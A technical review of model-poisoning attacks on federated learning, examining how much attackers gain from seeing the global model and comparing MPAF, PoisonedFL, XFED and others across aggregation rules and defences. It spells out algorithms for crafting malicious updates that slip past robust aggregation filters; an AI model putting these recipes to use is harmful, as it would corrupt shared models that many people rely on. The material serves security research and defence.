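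The attacker can also compute the size of honest updates. This size changes during training, so an update that would have passed in round 10 may stand out in round 400. An attacker using projected gradient ascent needs this size to scale the malicious update, unless the server uses a fixed norm bound that the attacker knows.

Finally, an attacker that receives the model in two successive rounds can work out what the earlier round did, since

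θ_t − θ_{t−1} = η·A(Δ_1, …, Δ_n)

where the updates are those of round t − 1. If the server uses plain averaging with equal weights, and the attacker knows η, n and the f updates it sent itself, it can recover the honest clients' average exactly:

[n(θ_t − θ_{t−1})/η − (sum of the malicious updates)] / (n − f)

When the server uses a robust aggregation rule, the attacker learns only the combined result, but it can still check whether its own updates had any effect. Some attacks use these observations over many rounds.

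*FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker that uses past global models to predict the next one. The attacker averages the changes between the last several global models and subtracts an estimate of its own contribution, assuming that the other clients' average update changes slowly. It adds the result and the update it plans to send to θ_t to approximate θ_{t+1}, the model that honest clients will receive next. When the real θ_{t+1} arrives, the attacker compares the two models' outputs on its own clean images and corrects its prediction method. The attacker has to predict θ_{t+1} because it sees only the model at the start of a round. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) describes an attacker that cannot see the parameters the current round will produce and can influence them only through its own update.

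The table shows which attacks need which calculation.

| Attack | Benign reference | Direction that raises the loss | Size or spread of honest updates | Change since earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enormous update against plain averaging | No | No | No | No |
| Random noise of an arbitrary size | No | No | No | No |
| Random noise resembling honest updates | No | No | Yes | No |
| A Little Is Enough | Yes | No | Yes | No |
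| Fang and colleagues | Yes (signs) | No | Yes | No |
| Shejwalkar and Houmansadr | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Projected gradient ascent | Yes, for most robust rules | Yes | Yes, unless the attacker knows the bound | No |
| Iftee and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An attacker that wants to move the global model towards a particular target model also needs θ_t, because its updates have to point from θ_t to the target. MPAF does this with fake clients and a randomly chosen target, and the attacker needs no data.

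Even crude attacks can depend indirectly on the current global model. *Towards Attack-tolerant Federated Learning via Critical Parameter Analysis* (2023) lists label flipping and Gaussian noise as simple attacks that require no prior knowledge of the overall data distribution. But its noise follows the distribution of the client's own local model, so the attacker has to examine that model first. A label-flipping attacker doesn't need to see θ_t, but the client's genuine software downloads it and trains it on the mislabelled data, so the malicious update starts from the same current parameters as an honest one.

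### Working from an out-of-date model

A malicious client sends an update only when the server has picked it, and in those rounds it has just received θ_t. An attacker therefore works from an old model only in unusual cases, such as when it prepared its updates before training or computes them on a central machine that cannot reach the client before the round's deadline. The server may also have a way to hide the current model.

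A small example shows what the attacker loses. Suppose the model has one parameter, x, which starts at 8, and the loss is ½x², so the gradient is x and the loss is lowest at x = 0. Each round, ten clients send gradients, and the server subtracts half of their average from x. If all ten are honest, x halves every round and reaches 0.5 after four rounds. Now suppose two clients are malicious and the server drops any gradient more than twice the median size.

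An attacker that knows x sends −2x from both clients, the largest gradient the server accepts. The average gradient is then (8x − 4x)/10 = 0.4x, so x shrinks by only a fifth per round. An attacker that saw the model only at the start sends −16 every round. This works equally well in the first round, but in the second, x is 6.4, the limit is 12.8, and the server drops both malicious gradients. From then on, training proceeds as if the attacker were not there.

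The table also shows what happens if the server treats large gradients differently.

| What the malicious clients send | What the server does with large gradients | x at the start and after each of four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all clients honest) | Drops them | 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 |
| −2x | Drops them | 8, 6.4, 5.12, 4.10, 3.28 |
| −16 every round | Drops them | 8, 6.4, 3.2, 1.6, 0.8 |
| −16 every round | Shortens them to twice the median | 8, 6.4, 5.12, 4.10, 3.28 |
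| −16 every round | Averages them unchanged | 8, 6.4, 5.44, 4.86, 4.52 |

How much the current global model helps the attacker depends on the aggregation rule. It helps a great deal when the server drops large gradients. It doesn't help under norm bounding, where the server shortens large gradients, because the server then corrects the size itself and the attacker can misjudge it without weakening the attack. With plain averaging, an attacker that keeps sending −16 does more damage than one that limits itself to −2x.

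An attacker can partly make up for an old model by predicting how the model has changed. In the example, x falls by a fifth in each round of a successful attack, so an attacker one round behind could send −1.6 times the previous value, which equals −2x. Because it knows everything about this example, it could also calculate the whole sequence from the starting value without seeing the model again. A real attacker cannot do this exactly because it lacks the honest clients' data, but it can train its own surrogate model and use that in place of θ_t.

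The example overstates how useful an old gradient is to the attacker, because with one parameter the old gradient always points the right way. In a larger model, the direction changes as some parameters settle before others. Suppose we add a second parameter, y, which also starts at 8 and contributes 0.1y² to the loss. The gradient is now (x, 0.2y), which is (8, 1.6) at the start and points mostly along x. After four honest rounds, x is 0.5 and y is about 5.25, so the gradient is about (0.5, 1.05) and points mostly along y. A small update along the old direction now raises the loss only about 60 per cent as much as one of the same length along the current gradient, and shortening the update does not correct the error in direction.

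No one appears to have published an experiment that varies only the age of the attacker's model. Fang and colleagues measured how often an attacker with θ_t correctly guesses the direction in which a parameter will change, but not how much worse its guesses get when the model is 5 or 50 rounds old.

### What the experiments compare

Experiments that vary the attacker's knowledge usually give it the global model in every setting. In *FedRecover* (2022), an attacker with partial knowledge has the global model, the loss function, and the data and updates of its own clients. Full knowledge adds the other clients' data and updates and the aggregation rule. In *Covert Model Poisoning Against Federated Learning* (2021), the partial-knowledge attacker has both the global model and the aggregation rule. If an attack in such work does almost as well with partial knowledge as with full knowledge, this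 suggests that the attacker can manage without the honest clients' data, but not that it can manage without the current global model θ_t.

The label-flipping experiments of Shejwalkar and colleagues include attackers with no access to the global model. Their static attack replaces each label by a fixed rule and uses no model. In their dynamic attack, the attacker trains a surrogate model on the honest data it has, then gives each sample the label to which the surrogate assigns the lowest probability. Which attack worked better depended on the dataset, so the surrogate did not always help.

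They also tested the attack without knowledge of the network's architecture, using only FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. The global model was a LeNet, a small image-recognition network, and the attacker built its surrogate from a different network with two convolutional layers. The attack did less damage than when the surrogate had the right architecture. Neither surrogate had the global model's parameters, so the comparison does not show how much more damage the attacker could do with the real model. In every case the clients' own software computed the updates from θ_t, so a poor surrogate affected only the choice of false labels.

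Iftee and colleagues come closer to comparing a surrogate with the real model. They study federated test-time adaptation, in which clients keep adjusting a trained model to the unlabelled images they encounter, and the server combines their adjustments. In the main comparison, the adjustments make the model more confident in its predictions, and the server uses federated averaging. The images come from CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, with heavy distortions such as noise and blur. Five of the ten clients are malicious. They alter half of the images in each batch but cannot write updates directly.

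Iftee and colleagues' figures do not support their claim that attackers with full access consistently did more damage than "grey-box" attackers, which use a surrogate. They tested eight ways of choosing the altered images on each of two datasets, and measured overall accuracy on the honest clients' images and the malicious clients' unaltered ones. The grey-box attack lowered accuracy more in 5 of the 16 comparisons. The gap was below 0.7 percentage points in all but one comparison, where the grey-box attack was ahead by 2.4 points, and averaged over all 16, the two attacks differed by about 0.01 points. For the honest clients alone, full access did more damage in 12 of the 16 cases, but never by more than 0.6 points. With the method that Iftee and colleagues favour on CIFAR100, honest clients' accuracy fell from 68.1 per cent to 54.6 with full access and 55.2 with a surrogate. One row of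 the table appears to contain a misprint, because its overall accuracy is about 4 points higher than the average of its two parts. If the error is in the overall figure, full access had a clear advantage in that case.

These small gaps are more striking because the attacker with full access also had the honest clients' images and the gradients used during adaptation. But it is unclear whether the grey-box attacker lacked θ_t. According to the main description, it can observe the global model in every round and use it to correct the surrogate, but according to the appendix, it cannot observe the parameters. If the main description applies to the experiments, they compare two attackers that both receive the global model. The setting also favors surrogates, because the model has finished its main training and adaptation changes it relatively little. A surrogate might diverge from the global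 model much faster when that model is learning from scratch.

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, define three levels of attacker knowledge, all of which include the global model. Local differential privacy means each client adds random noise to what it sends, so the server can learn little about any one sample. An attacker with local knowledge knows neither the number of honest clients nor what they send. Partial knowledge adds the number, and global knowledge also adds the honest clients' reports, which the attacker intercepts. An attacker with these reports needs the global model less. Clients in these systems return whole models instead of differences, and the paper's attacks on robust aggregation rules mostly start from the centre of the honest reports rather than from θ_t.

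Knowing the number of honest clients appeared to help the attacker in an experiment by Wang and colleagues. They used 20 clients with similar data, 2 of them malicious, and no robust aggregation rule. When clients added noise to their gradients, the model's error rate on Fashion-MNIST clothing images was 22 per cent without an attack. An attacker with local knowledge raised it to 56 per cent by training from θ_t with the loss reversed. An attacker that also knew the number of honest clients raised it to 90 per cent, the rate for random guessing.

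But the two attackers also used different methods. The one with more knowledge chose a harmful model θ*, estimated the honest clients' models as θ_est by training on its own data, and sent

[nθ* − (n − f)θ_est] / f

from each malicious client, so that the average would come out close to θ*. With 20 clients, 2 of them malicious, this is 10θ* − 9θ_est, which multiplies the harmful change tenfold. An attacker that didn't know the number of clients could have guessed it, or simply enlarged its update. Results with robust rules suggest that size was indeed responsible. With 3 of the 20 clients malicious and Multi-Krum as the rule, reversed training raised the error to 31 per cent, but the better-informed attack left it at 22. With the trimmed mean, which cuts extreme values without discarding the whole update, the better-informed attack was ahead, by 39 per cent to 32.

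Another comparison in the same experiments is more informative about θ_t. LDP-FL, one of the three privacy systems, lets clients send only one of two values for each parameter, so a malicious client cannot gain by sending anything larger. Wang and colleagues' random attack on this system uses no model. In another of their attacks, the malicious clients train from θ_t with the loss reversed, then send the higher value for each parameter that ends up above the midpoint and the lower value for the rest. The table gives the error rates, again with 2 of 20 clients malicious and no robust rule.

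| Data and network | No attack | Random values | Reversed training from θ_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 11% | 56% | 88% |
| Fashion-MNIST, small network | 19% | 55% | 87% |
| CIFAR10, small network | 33% | 61% | 89% |
| CIFAR10, ResNet-18 | 22% | 32% | 52% |

Using the model added between 20 and 32 points to the error. This is probably the best evidence of how much direction matters when size is fixed, but it has several weaknesses. Wang and colleagues describe the random reports as vectors of 0s and 1s, and the sizes match only if these stand for the two permitted values. The attacker that used θ_t also needed its own training data to compute a gradient. Random values that change each round partly cancel out, so an attacker without the model might do better by pushing in the same arbitrary direction every round. In the other two privacy systems, even the random attack needs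 θ_t, because the attacker sends the global model with noise added.

### Keeping the model from clients

Hiding θ_t would not protect a server that uses plain averaging. If the server bounded or filtered updates, hiding the model would make it harder for the attacker to choose a harmful direction and a plausible size for a malicious update. But clients have to train the model, so to hide it the server must either run it where the device's owner cannot inspect it or give the client only part of it.

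A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor whose code and data the rest of the device cannot read or change. *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone* (2022) describes these environments as protecting a program even from a compromised operating system or a physical attack, and uses them to stop attackers, including malicious clients, from extracting private information about the training data. *Pelta* (2023) uses them to hide some layers of the model from clients. It defends against evasion, in which an attacker copies the model from the device's memory and computes small changes to an input that make the model misclassify it. A follow-up paper, *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments* (2023), defends against the same attack.

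Protection against evasion does not necessarily prevent poisoning. Hiding a few layers can stop an attacker from calculating how the model's output depends on an input, which it needs to know to alter that input for evasion. But poisoning only requires harmful changes to the model's parameters, and the attacker can still read and change those in the visible layers.

Sealing the whole training program would be a stronger defence, mainly because the attacker could no longer write its own update. *SecFL* (2021), which addresses malicious clients that tamper with their data or updates, goes in this direction. It uses protected hardware such as Intel's SGX, and one component checks that clients comply with an agreed procedure before they join the training. As with attestation, the attacker could still supply mislabelled samples. Because sealing both hides the model and stops the attacker from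 writing updates, an experiment that found less damage with sealed training would not show how much of the improvement came from hiding the model.

Requiring protected hardware also restricts who can take part. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues noted in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) that many phones lacked it. A server could exclude those phones and lose their data, or it could send them the model unprotected. An attacker would then use the unprotected phones. No published work appears to measure how much hiding the model this way reduces untargeted poisoning.

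Encryption in federated learning usually protects the clients' updates and leaves the global model readable. *PDLRecover* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is an example that works without a server. Each client splits its update into shares and sends them to the other clients. The shares are points on a random polynomial whose value at zero is the update. Enough shares determine the polynomial, but fewer reveal nothing about the update. Because shares of different updates can be added, the clients can compute the combined result without seeing one another's updates. Every client still has the whole global model at the end, so a malicious client can still use it in an attack.

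Hiding the model as well would require clients to train on encrypted parameters. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers, but Wang and colleagues describe its computational overhead as heavy even when it only protects what clients send. Training under encryption would require even more computation. A malicious client could still send an arbitrary encrypted update, and the server would find it harder to measure that update's size.

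Splitting the model avoids both special hardware and encrypted training. In split learning, the client holds only the first layers and never sees the rest, which stay on the server. It passes a batch of data through its layers and sends the intermediate results to the server, which runs the remaining layers and returns the gradients the client needs. Split federated learning, or SplitFed, has many clients do this and combines their copies of the first layers much as federated averaging would.

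The main drawbacks of splitting the model are more communication and less privacy. In ordinary federated learning, a client downloads one model and uploads one update per round. With a split model, a client that has 500 samples and goes through them five times in batches of 10 would have to exchange data with the server 250 times. The intermediate results also carry information about the client's data, and the server usually needs the labels too.

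Researchers have tested split models, but not the hardware schemes, against untargeted attacks. *Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning* (2022) adapts model-poisoning attacks on the median and the trimmed mean, with a fifth of the clients malicious. The attacker can modify only its own clients' part of the model, but it knows the honest clients' gradients. *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in SplitFed Learning* (2023) studies attackers that flip labels at random or change them all to a single class. Neither study isolates the effect of hiding the server's layers, because knowing the honest gradients may replace much of what the first attacker would have learned from the full model, and the attackers in the second don't need the model.

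Splitting the model also gives malicious clients more to tamper with. *TOFD* (2026) lists attacks on the input data, the labels, the client's parameters and the intermediate results, as well as combinations of these. A client that sends false intermediate results can corrupt the server's training of layers that the client has never seen.

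## Whether the attacker needs anything besides the global model

The attacks that do the most damage to robust aggregation rules assume more than access to the current global model θ_t. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tailored attack requires knowing the server's aggregation rule. Several attacks start from honest clients' updates, or from genuine data used to estimate them. Most also have all the malicious clients send the same or nearly the same update, so someone has to coordinate them. If real attackers cannot meet these conditions, experiments that assume them overstate the danger.

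Fang and colleagues partly answered this objection by showing that an attacker using only its own clients' data often loses little effectiveness. But their attacker had genuine data from a fifth of the clients and knew the aggregation rule. Four attacks published between 2022 and 2026 need fewer of these advantages.

### Pulling the model towards a bad one

Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, gave the attacker nothing except the global models that the server sends it. The attacker runs fake clients, which have no genuine data. Before the attack, it makes a base model θ′ with the same architecture as the global model and random parameters, so that θ′ does little better than guessing. In each round, every fake client that the server picks subtracts the model it has just received from θ′ and sends

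Δ_m = λ(θ′ − θ_t)

where λ is a large number, one million by default. The attacker does not need to know the aggregation rule or the server's learning rate. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) describes this as the simplest attack of its kind, at one end of a range of attacks that differ in cost and impact.

Under plain averaging, the formula can send the global model far past the base model θ′, which ruins it just as well as reaching θ′ would. Cao and Gong used a λ of 1,000,000, 1,000 genuine clients, 100 fake ones and, for two of their datasets, a server learning rate of 0.01. At that learning rate, the fake clients' combined push is 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 100/1,100, or about 909 times the distance to θ′. Under the median or the trimmed mean, the size of λ hardly matters once it is large, because these rules limit the shift to the spread of the honest values. In Cao and Gong's tests with the trimmed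 mean, any λ of at least 1 was large enough.

They ran the attack on MNIST (digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) and Purchase (shopping records), with every client taking part in every round. Under plain averaging, the global model was reduced to random guessing when there were only 1 per cent as many fake clients as genuine ones. With the trimmed mean on Purchase, they report a 32 per cent drop in accuracy when there were 10 per cent as many fake clients as genuine ones, and a 49 per cent drop at 25 per cent, which is a fifth of all clients. The server knew how many fake clients took part and trimmed accordingly.

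Shortening long updates before applying the trimmed mean did not stop the attack on Fashion-MNIST. The model reached 85 per cent accuracy without an attack but at most 68 per cent under attack, whatever bound the server set on update length. Tighter bounds weakened the attack but also slowed honest training.

Cao and Gong compared MPAF with two cruder attacks that use equally little knowledge. In one, the fake clients send greatly enlarged random noise. In the other, called the history attack, they send −λ(θ_t − θ_{t−1}) to oppose the last change in the global model. Both attacks ruined models trained with plain averaging, but they lowered accuracy by at most 4 per cent with the trimmed mean on the Purchase dataset. Cao and Gong suspected that the fake updates cancelled one another because their direction changed from round to round.

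### Why the direction has to stay the same

The history attack reverses its own changes as soon as they have any effect. Suppose a parameter's best value is 0, honest training closes a tenth of the gap each round, and the attacker can shift the parameter by 0.1 per round. The first push raises the parameter by 0.1. The attacker sees the rise and pushes down, then sees a fall in the next round and pushes up again.

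The table shows how far the parameter ends up from its best value when the attacker reverses its push every round, chooses the direction by coin toss, or always pushes the same way. The coin-toss figures are typical distances.

| Direction of the push | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed every round | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Random every round | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
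| The same every round | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.99 |

All three attackers push equally hard in any one round, so a rule that evaluates each round separately has no basis for treating them differently. Yet the attacker that keeps pushing in the same direction moves the parameter about twenty times as far as the one that keeps reversing direction.

In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (CVPR 2025), Xie, Fang and Gong looked for this effect in existing attacks. On MNIST with trimmed-mean aggregation, they tracked the direction in which Fang and colleagues' attack and MPAF pushed each parameter, and many of these directions reversed from one round to the next.

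An attack that opposes honest updates has to change direction when they do. MPAF pushes the global model toward a fixed target model θ′, but its push on a parameter reverses when the parameter passes its value in θ′. Under the median or the trimmed mean, the push doesn't weaken near that value, so the parameter will tend to hover there. The values in θ′ are chosen at random and usually lie in much the same range as trained ones, so many parameters may reach their targets early.

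### Predicting the next model

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control*, used past global models to replace the honest clients' updates. Their attacker predicts the next global model from the earlier ones and treats the prediction as its benign reference. The simplest possible prediction would be that the last change repeats itself:

θ̂_{t+1} = θ_t + (θ_t − θ_{t−1})

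A parameter that went from 8 to 6.4 would go to 4.8. The attacker then fine-tunes the predicted model until its accuracy is poor, while keeping its parameters close to the prediction. If θ̃ is the result, the corresponding update is

θ̃ − θ_t = (θ̂_{t+1} − θ_t) + (θ̃ − θ̂_{t+1})

The first part resembles an honest update, and the second is a small harmful change.

*Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control* assumes no knowledge of the aggregation rule or of honest clients' updates. The attacker must still keep a record of past global models, and would ordinarily need some data to tell when the fine-tuned model is bad enough. The attacker's predictions also become less reliable once the attack succeeds, because the past models then reflect its own updates. If it fine-tunes afresh in each round, the harmful part may also change direction.

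Zhang and colleagues report that the attack did more damage than six earlier ones. They also adapted it to lower accuracy by a chosen amount. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* describes another way to do this. Like MPAF, its attack steers the global model towards a poisoned reference model, but it uses feedback to adjust the malicious updates, so the attacker controls how fast the global model approaches the reference model and where it stops.

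### A fixed direction with an adjustable size

Xie and colleagues' own attack, PoisonedFL, is based mainly on consistency. At the start, the attacker randomly chooses +1 or −1 for each parameter. This list of signs, s, stays fixed throughout training, and the fake clients push parameters only in those directions.

The attacker only has to keep pushing the model in the same direction s, which has nothing to do with the gradient and need not be harmful at first. A small random change hardly affects a large model, but Xie and colleagues found that a model does little better than guessing once it has moved far enough along a random direction.

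The difficult part is choosing sizes that the server will accept. Let G = θ_t − θ_{t−1} be the last change in the global model, and Δ′ the update that the fake clients sent in that round. In each new round, the attacker

1. shortens or lengthens Δ′ until it is as long as G, and subtracts it from G to get a rough estimate of the honest contribution,
2. drops the signs of this estimate and scales it to length 1, which gives a list of relative sizes v_t,
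3. multiplies v_t by c_t‖G‖, where c_t starts at 8, and
4. gives each parameter its sign from s.

All the fake clients send the result,

Δ_m = c_t‖G‖ · v_t ⊙ s

where ⊙ means multiplying parameter by parameter. Suppose a model with two parameters has just changed by (0.4, 0.3), which has length 0.5, and the fake clients had sent (0.6, −0.8). Scaled to the same length, their update is (0.3, −0.4). Subtracting it leaves (0.1, 0.7), so the honest clients seem to have moved mainly the second parameter. The next malicious update is about (0.57, −3.96), with most of its length where honest updates are large too.

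To find out whether the server is rejecting its updates, the attacker counts how many of the global model's parameters moved in the direction given by s over the past 50 rounds. If the server had rejected every one of its updates, about half would match by chance. When the count is not significantly above half, the attacker multiplies c_t by 0.7, but never lets it fall below 0.5. The test is very sensitive. In a model with 1.66 million parameters, a match rate of 50.09 per cent, about 1,500 matches more than half, is significant at the 1 per cent level that Xie and colleagues used. The attacker can therefore adapt to a rule it does not know by watching the models that the server sends.

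### PoisonedFL's results

Xie and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, Purchase, CIFAR10 and FEMNIST. They used 1,200 genuine and 240 fake clients. The server picked 144 clients in each round, of which about 24 were fake. The table gives accuracies for two datasets. In the FLTrust defence, the server uses a small trusted dataset to judge updates. The FLAME defence filters out suspicious updates and shortens long ones.

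| Rule | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, MPAF | MNIST, PoisonedFL | Purchase, no attack | Purchase, MPAF | Purchase, PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 97.9% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 91.3% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 97.9% | 97.2% | 24.7% | 88.9% | 87.9% | 26.4% |
| Median | 95.3% | 91.3% | 13.5% | 83.3% | 62.7% | 29.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 97.9% | 88.7% | 11.3% | 91.7% | 65.0% | 46.1% |
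| Norm bounding | 97.7% | 69.0% | 9.7% | 91.7% | 74.0% | 29.3% |
| FLTrust | 96.6% | 96.6% | 11.4% | 78.6% | 76.6% | 32.7% |
| FLAME | 97.1% | 97.3% | 11.4% | 87.8% | 88.1% | 71.9% |

MPAF's enormous updates do not work against Multi-Krum, FLTrust and FLAME, which can detect them. PoisonedFL did serious damage under every rule. On CIFAR10, it reduced accuracy from about 65 per cent to between 10 and 20 per cent. Across five datasets and nine aggregation methods, it left the model at or near random guessing in 29 of 45 cases.

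Xie and colleagues gave older attacks access to every honest client's update, but these attacks, including those of Fang and colleagues and Baruch and colleagues, still usually did far less damage than PoisonedFL. An exception was the trimmed mean on Purchase, where Fang and colleagues' attack reduced accuracy to 30 per cent and PoisonedFL reduced it only to 46 per cent. PoisonedFL also needs a substantial number of fake clients to get past the stricter filters. When fake clients numbered 5 per cent of the genuine ones, it no longer broke Multi-Krum or FLAME, though it still broke the other defences.

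Two simplified versions of PoisonedFL show what the attacker gains from watching the global model. In one, Xie and colleagues replaced the adjustable size c_t‖G‖ with a constant 100,000. The attack worked about as well under the median, the trimmed mean and norm bounding, but much less well under Multi-Krum, which rejects whole updates. In the other, they gave every parameter the same size, which made a large difference under Multi-Krum and FLTrust but little under several other defences.

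They tested the two simplifications separately, but an attacker could combine them against the median and the trimmed mean, because only the sign of a value affects the result when the value is far outside the honest range. The attacker could send 100,000 times s in every round without looking at θ_t, and the same would probably work against norm bounding. It would need to know little more than the number of parameters in the model. Knowing the current global model may therefore help an attacker who keeps to one direction much less against these rules than the previous comparisons with random updates suggest, because the random updates changed direction every round. The received models matter most when the server rejects updates that look unusual.

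### Malicious clients that never communicate

MPAF and PoisonedFL rely on fake clients that one attacker coordinates. In XFED, which Mouri and colleagues designed for malware that works independently on each phone, malicious client k first trains honestly on its own data, which gives a local model θ_k. It then sends the server the model

θ_k + μψ

where ψ is a harmful direction of length 1 and μ is the distance to move along it. The more successful of their two versions uses

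ψ = −θ_k / ‖θ_k‖

and the other uses the reversed signs of θ_k, also scaled to length 1.

Mouri and colleagues' formula defines this quantity as the whole local model, but their prose calls it an update and refers to a direction in "gradient space". If the definition is taken literally, ψ points from the local model towards zero, and the client shrinks every parameter by the same proportion. All the malicious clients then push in nearly the same direction, because their local models all started from θ_t, and that direction changes little between rounds. This would give the attacker the consistency of PoisonedFL without an agreed list of signs. If the program uses the update Δ_k instead, each client pushes against its own honest update, and the clients' directions agree only as far as those updates do.

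The client sets μ from the global models it has received. For each parameter, it lists the changes between successive models and computes

median + λ · (median absolute deviation)

where the deviation is the typical distance of the changes from their median, and λ is 4 here. If a parameter changed by 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the median is 0.2 and the median absolute deviation is 0.1, so the result is 0.6. The length of the list of results for all parameters is μ. Mouri and colleagues argue that late in training, successive global models are about as far apart as honest clients' models are from one another, so that a shift of this size will look ordinary.

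They tested XFED on MNIST, EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR10, Purchase and a set of sensor records of human activity, with a fifth of the clients malicious. Most experiments imitated cross-silo learning with, for example, 40 clients for Fashion-MNIST and 50 for CIFAR10. The clients usually had similar data, except for the activity records. The next table shows by how many percentage points the better version of XFED and the two fake-client attacks reduced accuracy, averaged over the last tenth of training. Without an attack, accuracy was 93 to 95 per cent on MNIST and 80 to 87 per cent on CIFAR10.

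| Rule | MNIST, XFED | MNIST, MPAF | MNIST, PoisonedFL | CIFAR10, XFED | CIFAR10, MPAF | CIFAR10, PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 81.4 | 84.9 | 83.6 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 62.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 21.9 | 6.4 | 3.5 |
| Median | 12.2 | 5.2 | 8.3 | 26.1 | 8.9 | 38.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 5.6 | 14.0 | 51.2 | 8.3 | 50.9 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 6.1 |
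| FLAME | 79.2 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 67.5 | 11.5 | 8.9 |

XFED also cut MNIST accuracy by about 80 percentage points under three other defences (clipped clustering, SignGuard and FreqFed). Under two older rules, the median and the trimmed mean, it did less damage on MNIST than Fang and colleagues' attack.

The weaker result under Multi-Krum is expected, since XFED's clients cannot coordinate to send identical updates. Each client starts from its own honest model, so their models are about as far apart as honest ones, and the added shift moves them further from the honest group.

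Mouri and colleagues accept that FLTrust was the most reliable defence, which means trusted data on the server helps. When the server has no such data, they recommend Multi-Krum, provided that fewer than a fifth of clients are malicious.

Mouri and colleagues' figures for PoisonedFL are hard to reconcile with the original ones. On MNIST, Xie and colleagues report losses of 73 points under Multi-Krum, 85 under FLTrust and 86 under FLAME, while Mouri and colleagues found losses of 5, 7 and 4. In both studies, the attacker controlled about a fifth or a sixth of the clients. Similar data among clients probably doesn't explain the difference, because Xie and colleagues found that PoisonedFL still worked when honest clients had similar data. Taking part in every round probably doesn't explain it for FLTrust or FLAME either, since the attack remained effective at every participation rate they tested.

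The length of training may matter. Mouri and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST run lasted 250 rounds, and PoisonedFL lowers c_t only after watching 50 rounds. If the attacker waited for 50 new rounds before each adjustment, lowering c_t from 8 to its minimum of 0.5 would take 400 rounds. The networks and numbers of clients also differed. Until someone finds the cause, neither set of figures can reliably predict how PoisonedFL would perform in a new system.

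### What "no knowledge" leaves in

Papers on these attacks assume that the attacker receives the global models, even though they often describe it as having little or no knowledge. The table lists what each of the four attacks uses in a round.

| Attack | Global models | Genuine data | What sets the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPAF | The current one | None | A base model chosen in advance |
| Zhang and colleagues | Several past ones | Some, in all likelihood | Fine-tuning of the predicted model |
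| PoisonedFL | The current one, the one before it, and one from about 50 rounds earlier | None | A list of signs chosen in advance |
| XFED | The current one and a series of past ones | The client's own | The client's own local model |

The XFED attack cannot begin without an honest model trained on the compromised clients' data. Mouri and colleagues' description of the attacker allows access to that data, although they state in one place that XFED does not need it.

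An attacker without data may also be able to construct artificial training samples from the global models of many rounds, at least for simple images. Xie and colleagues did this with the models from 40 rounds, which they assumed were free of attacks. A classifier trained on the samples reached about 90 per cent accuracy on genuine MNIST images and 75 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. Fake clients could then use such samples in attacks that normally require genuine ones.

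The other unstated requirement is agreement between malicious clients. Mouri and colleagues define an attack as non-collusive if no two malicious clients share any information beyond what they knew before the round, such as their code, their data and earlier global models. Taken literally, this excludes almost every attack, because two malicious clients that the server picks in the same round both receive θ_t. If sharing the current model is allowed, the definition covers more attacks than they suggest. The malware could contain the base model θ′, or a seed from which each phone generates it, and every infected phone could then run MPAF by itself. The malware could also contain PoisonedFL's list of signs, though the phones would all need the same series of global models to produce identical updates.

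MPAF therefore showed, four years before XFED, that communication during training is unnecessary, although Cao and Gong ran it on fake clients. XFED may add a direction that the clients do not have to choose in advance, and update sizes that are less conspicuous than MPAF's. A real attacker gains little from not having to choose the direction in advance, since it has to distribute the malicious program anyway.

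### How often the server has to pick the attacker

Against plain averaging, the attacker needs only one malicious client in one round. Cao and Gong point out that a malicious client picked near the end of training could do great damage, however rare such clients are, because too few rounds remain to repair it. They object that Shejwalkar and colleagues judged plain averaging by what usually happens, and argue that security should depend on the worst case.

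Robust rules limit the damage from a single round, so the attacker has to take part repeatedly. Cao and Gong varied the share of clients picked per round from 1 to 100 per cent and found that this hardly affected MPAF, but they trained for more rounds when the share was lower. At 1 per cent, the MNIST run had 20,000 rounds, so each fake client still took part about 200 times. The server picked about 11 clients per round, of which one on average was fake. The experiment shows that low participation does not protect a server when the malicious share is high, but it provides little evidence about an attacker that the server rarely picks.

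Xie and colleagues' tests of participation rates have the same limitation. At a rate of 1 per cent, the server picked about 14 clients per round, and a sixth of all clients were fake. It picked at least one fake client in about 92 per cent of rounds, so the attacker saw nearly every global model.

PoisonedFL needs the global model from two successive rounds, because it measures the model's last change. If 0.1 per cent of a large population is malicious and the server picks 300 clients per round, the attacker receives a model in 26 per cent of rounds and two in succession about once in 15 rounds. At 0.01 per cent, the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical for model poisoning, the attacker receives two in succession about once in 1,100 rounds. It could compare models further apart, but the difference would then cover many rounds and could make honest updates seem much larger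 than they are. The attacker would also have few chances to send malicious updates, unless it could raise its share with fake clients.

XFED requires more because each client has to collect the models for itself. In Mouri and colleagues' cross-device experiments, the server picked 500 of 50,000 clients per round, so a given client took part once in 100 rounds on average. A client that saw only the models from its own rounds would be comparing models about 100 rounds apart, and would probably make μ far too large. This problem would not arise if the server sent the global model to all clients in every round, as it does in their general description, but Google's system sends it only to the phones it has selected.

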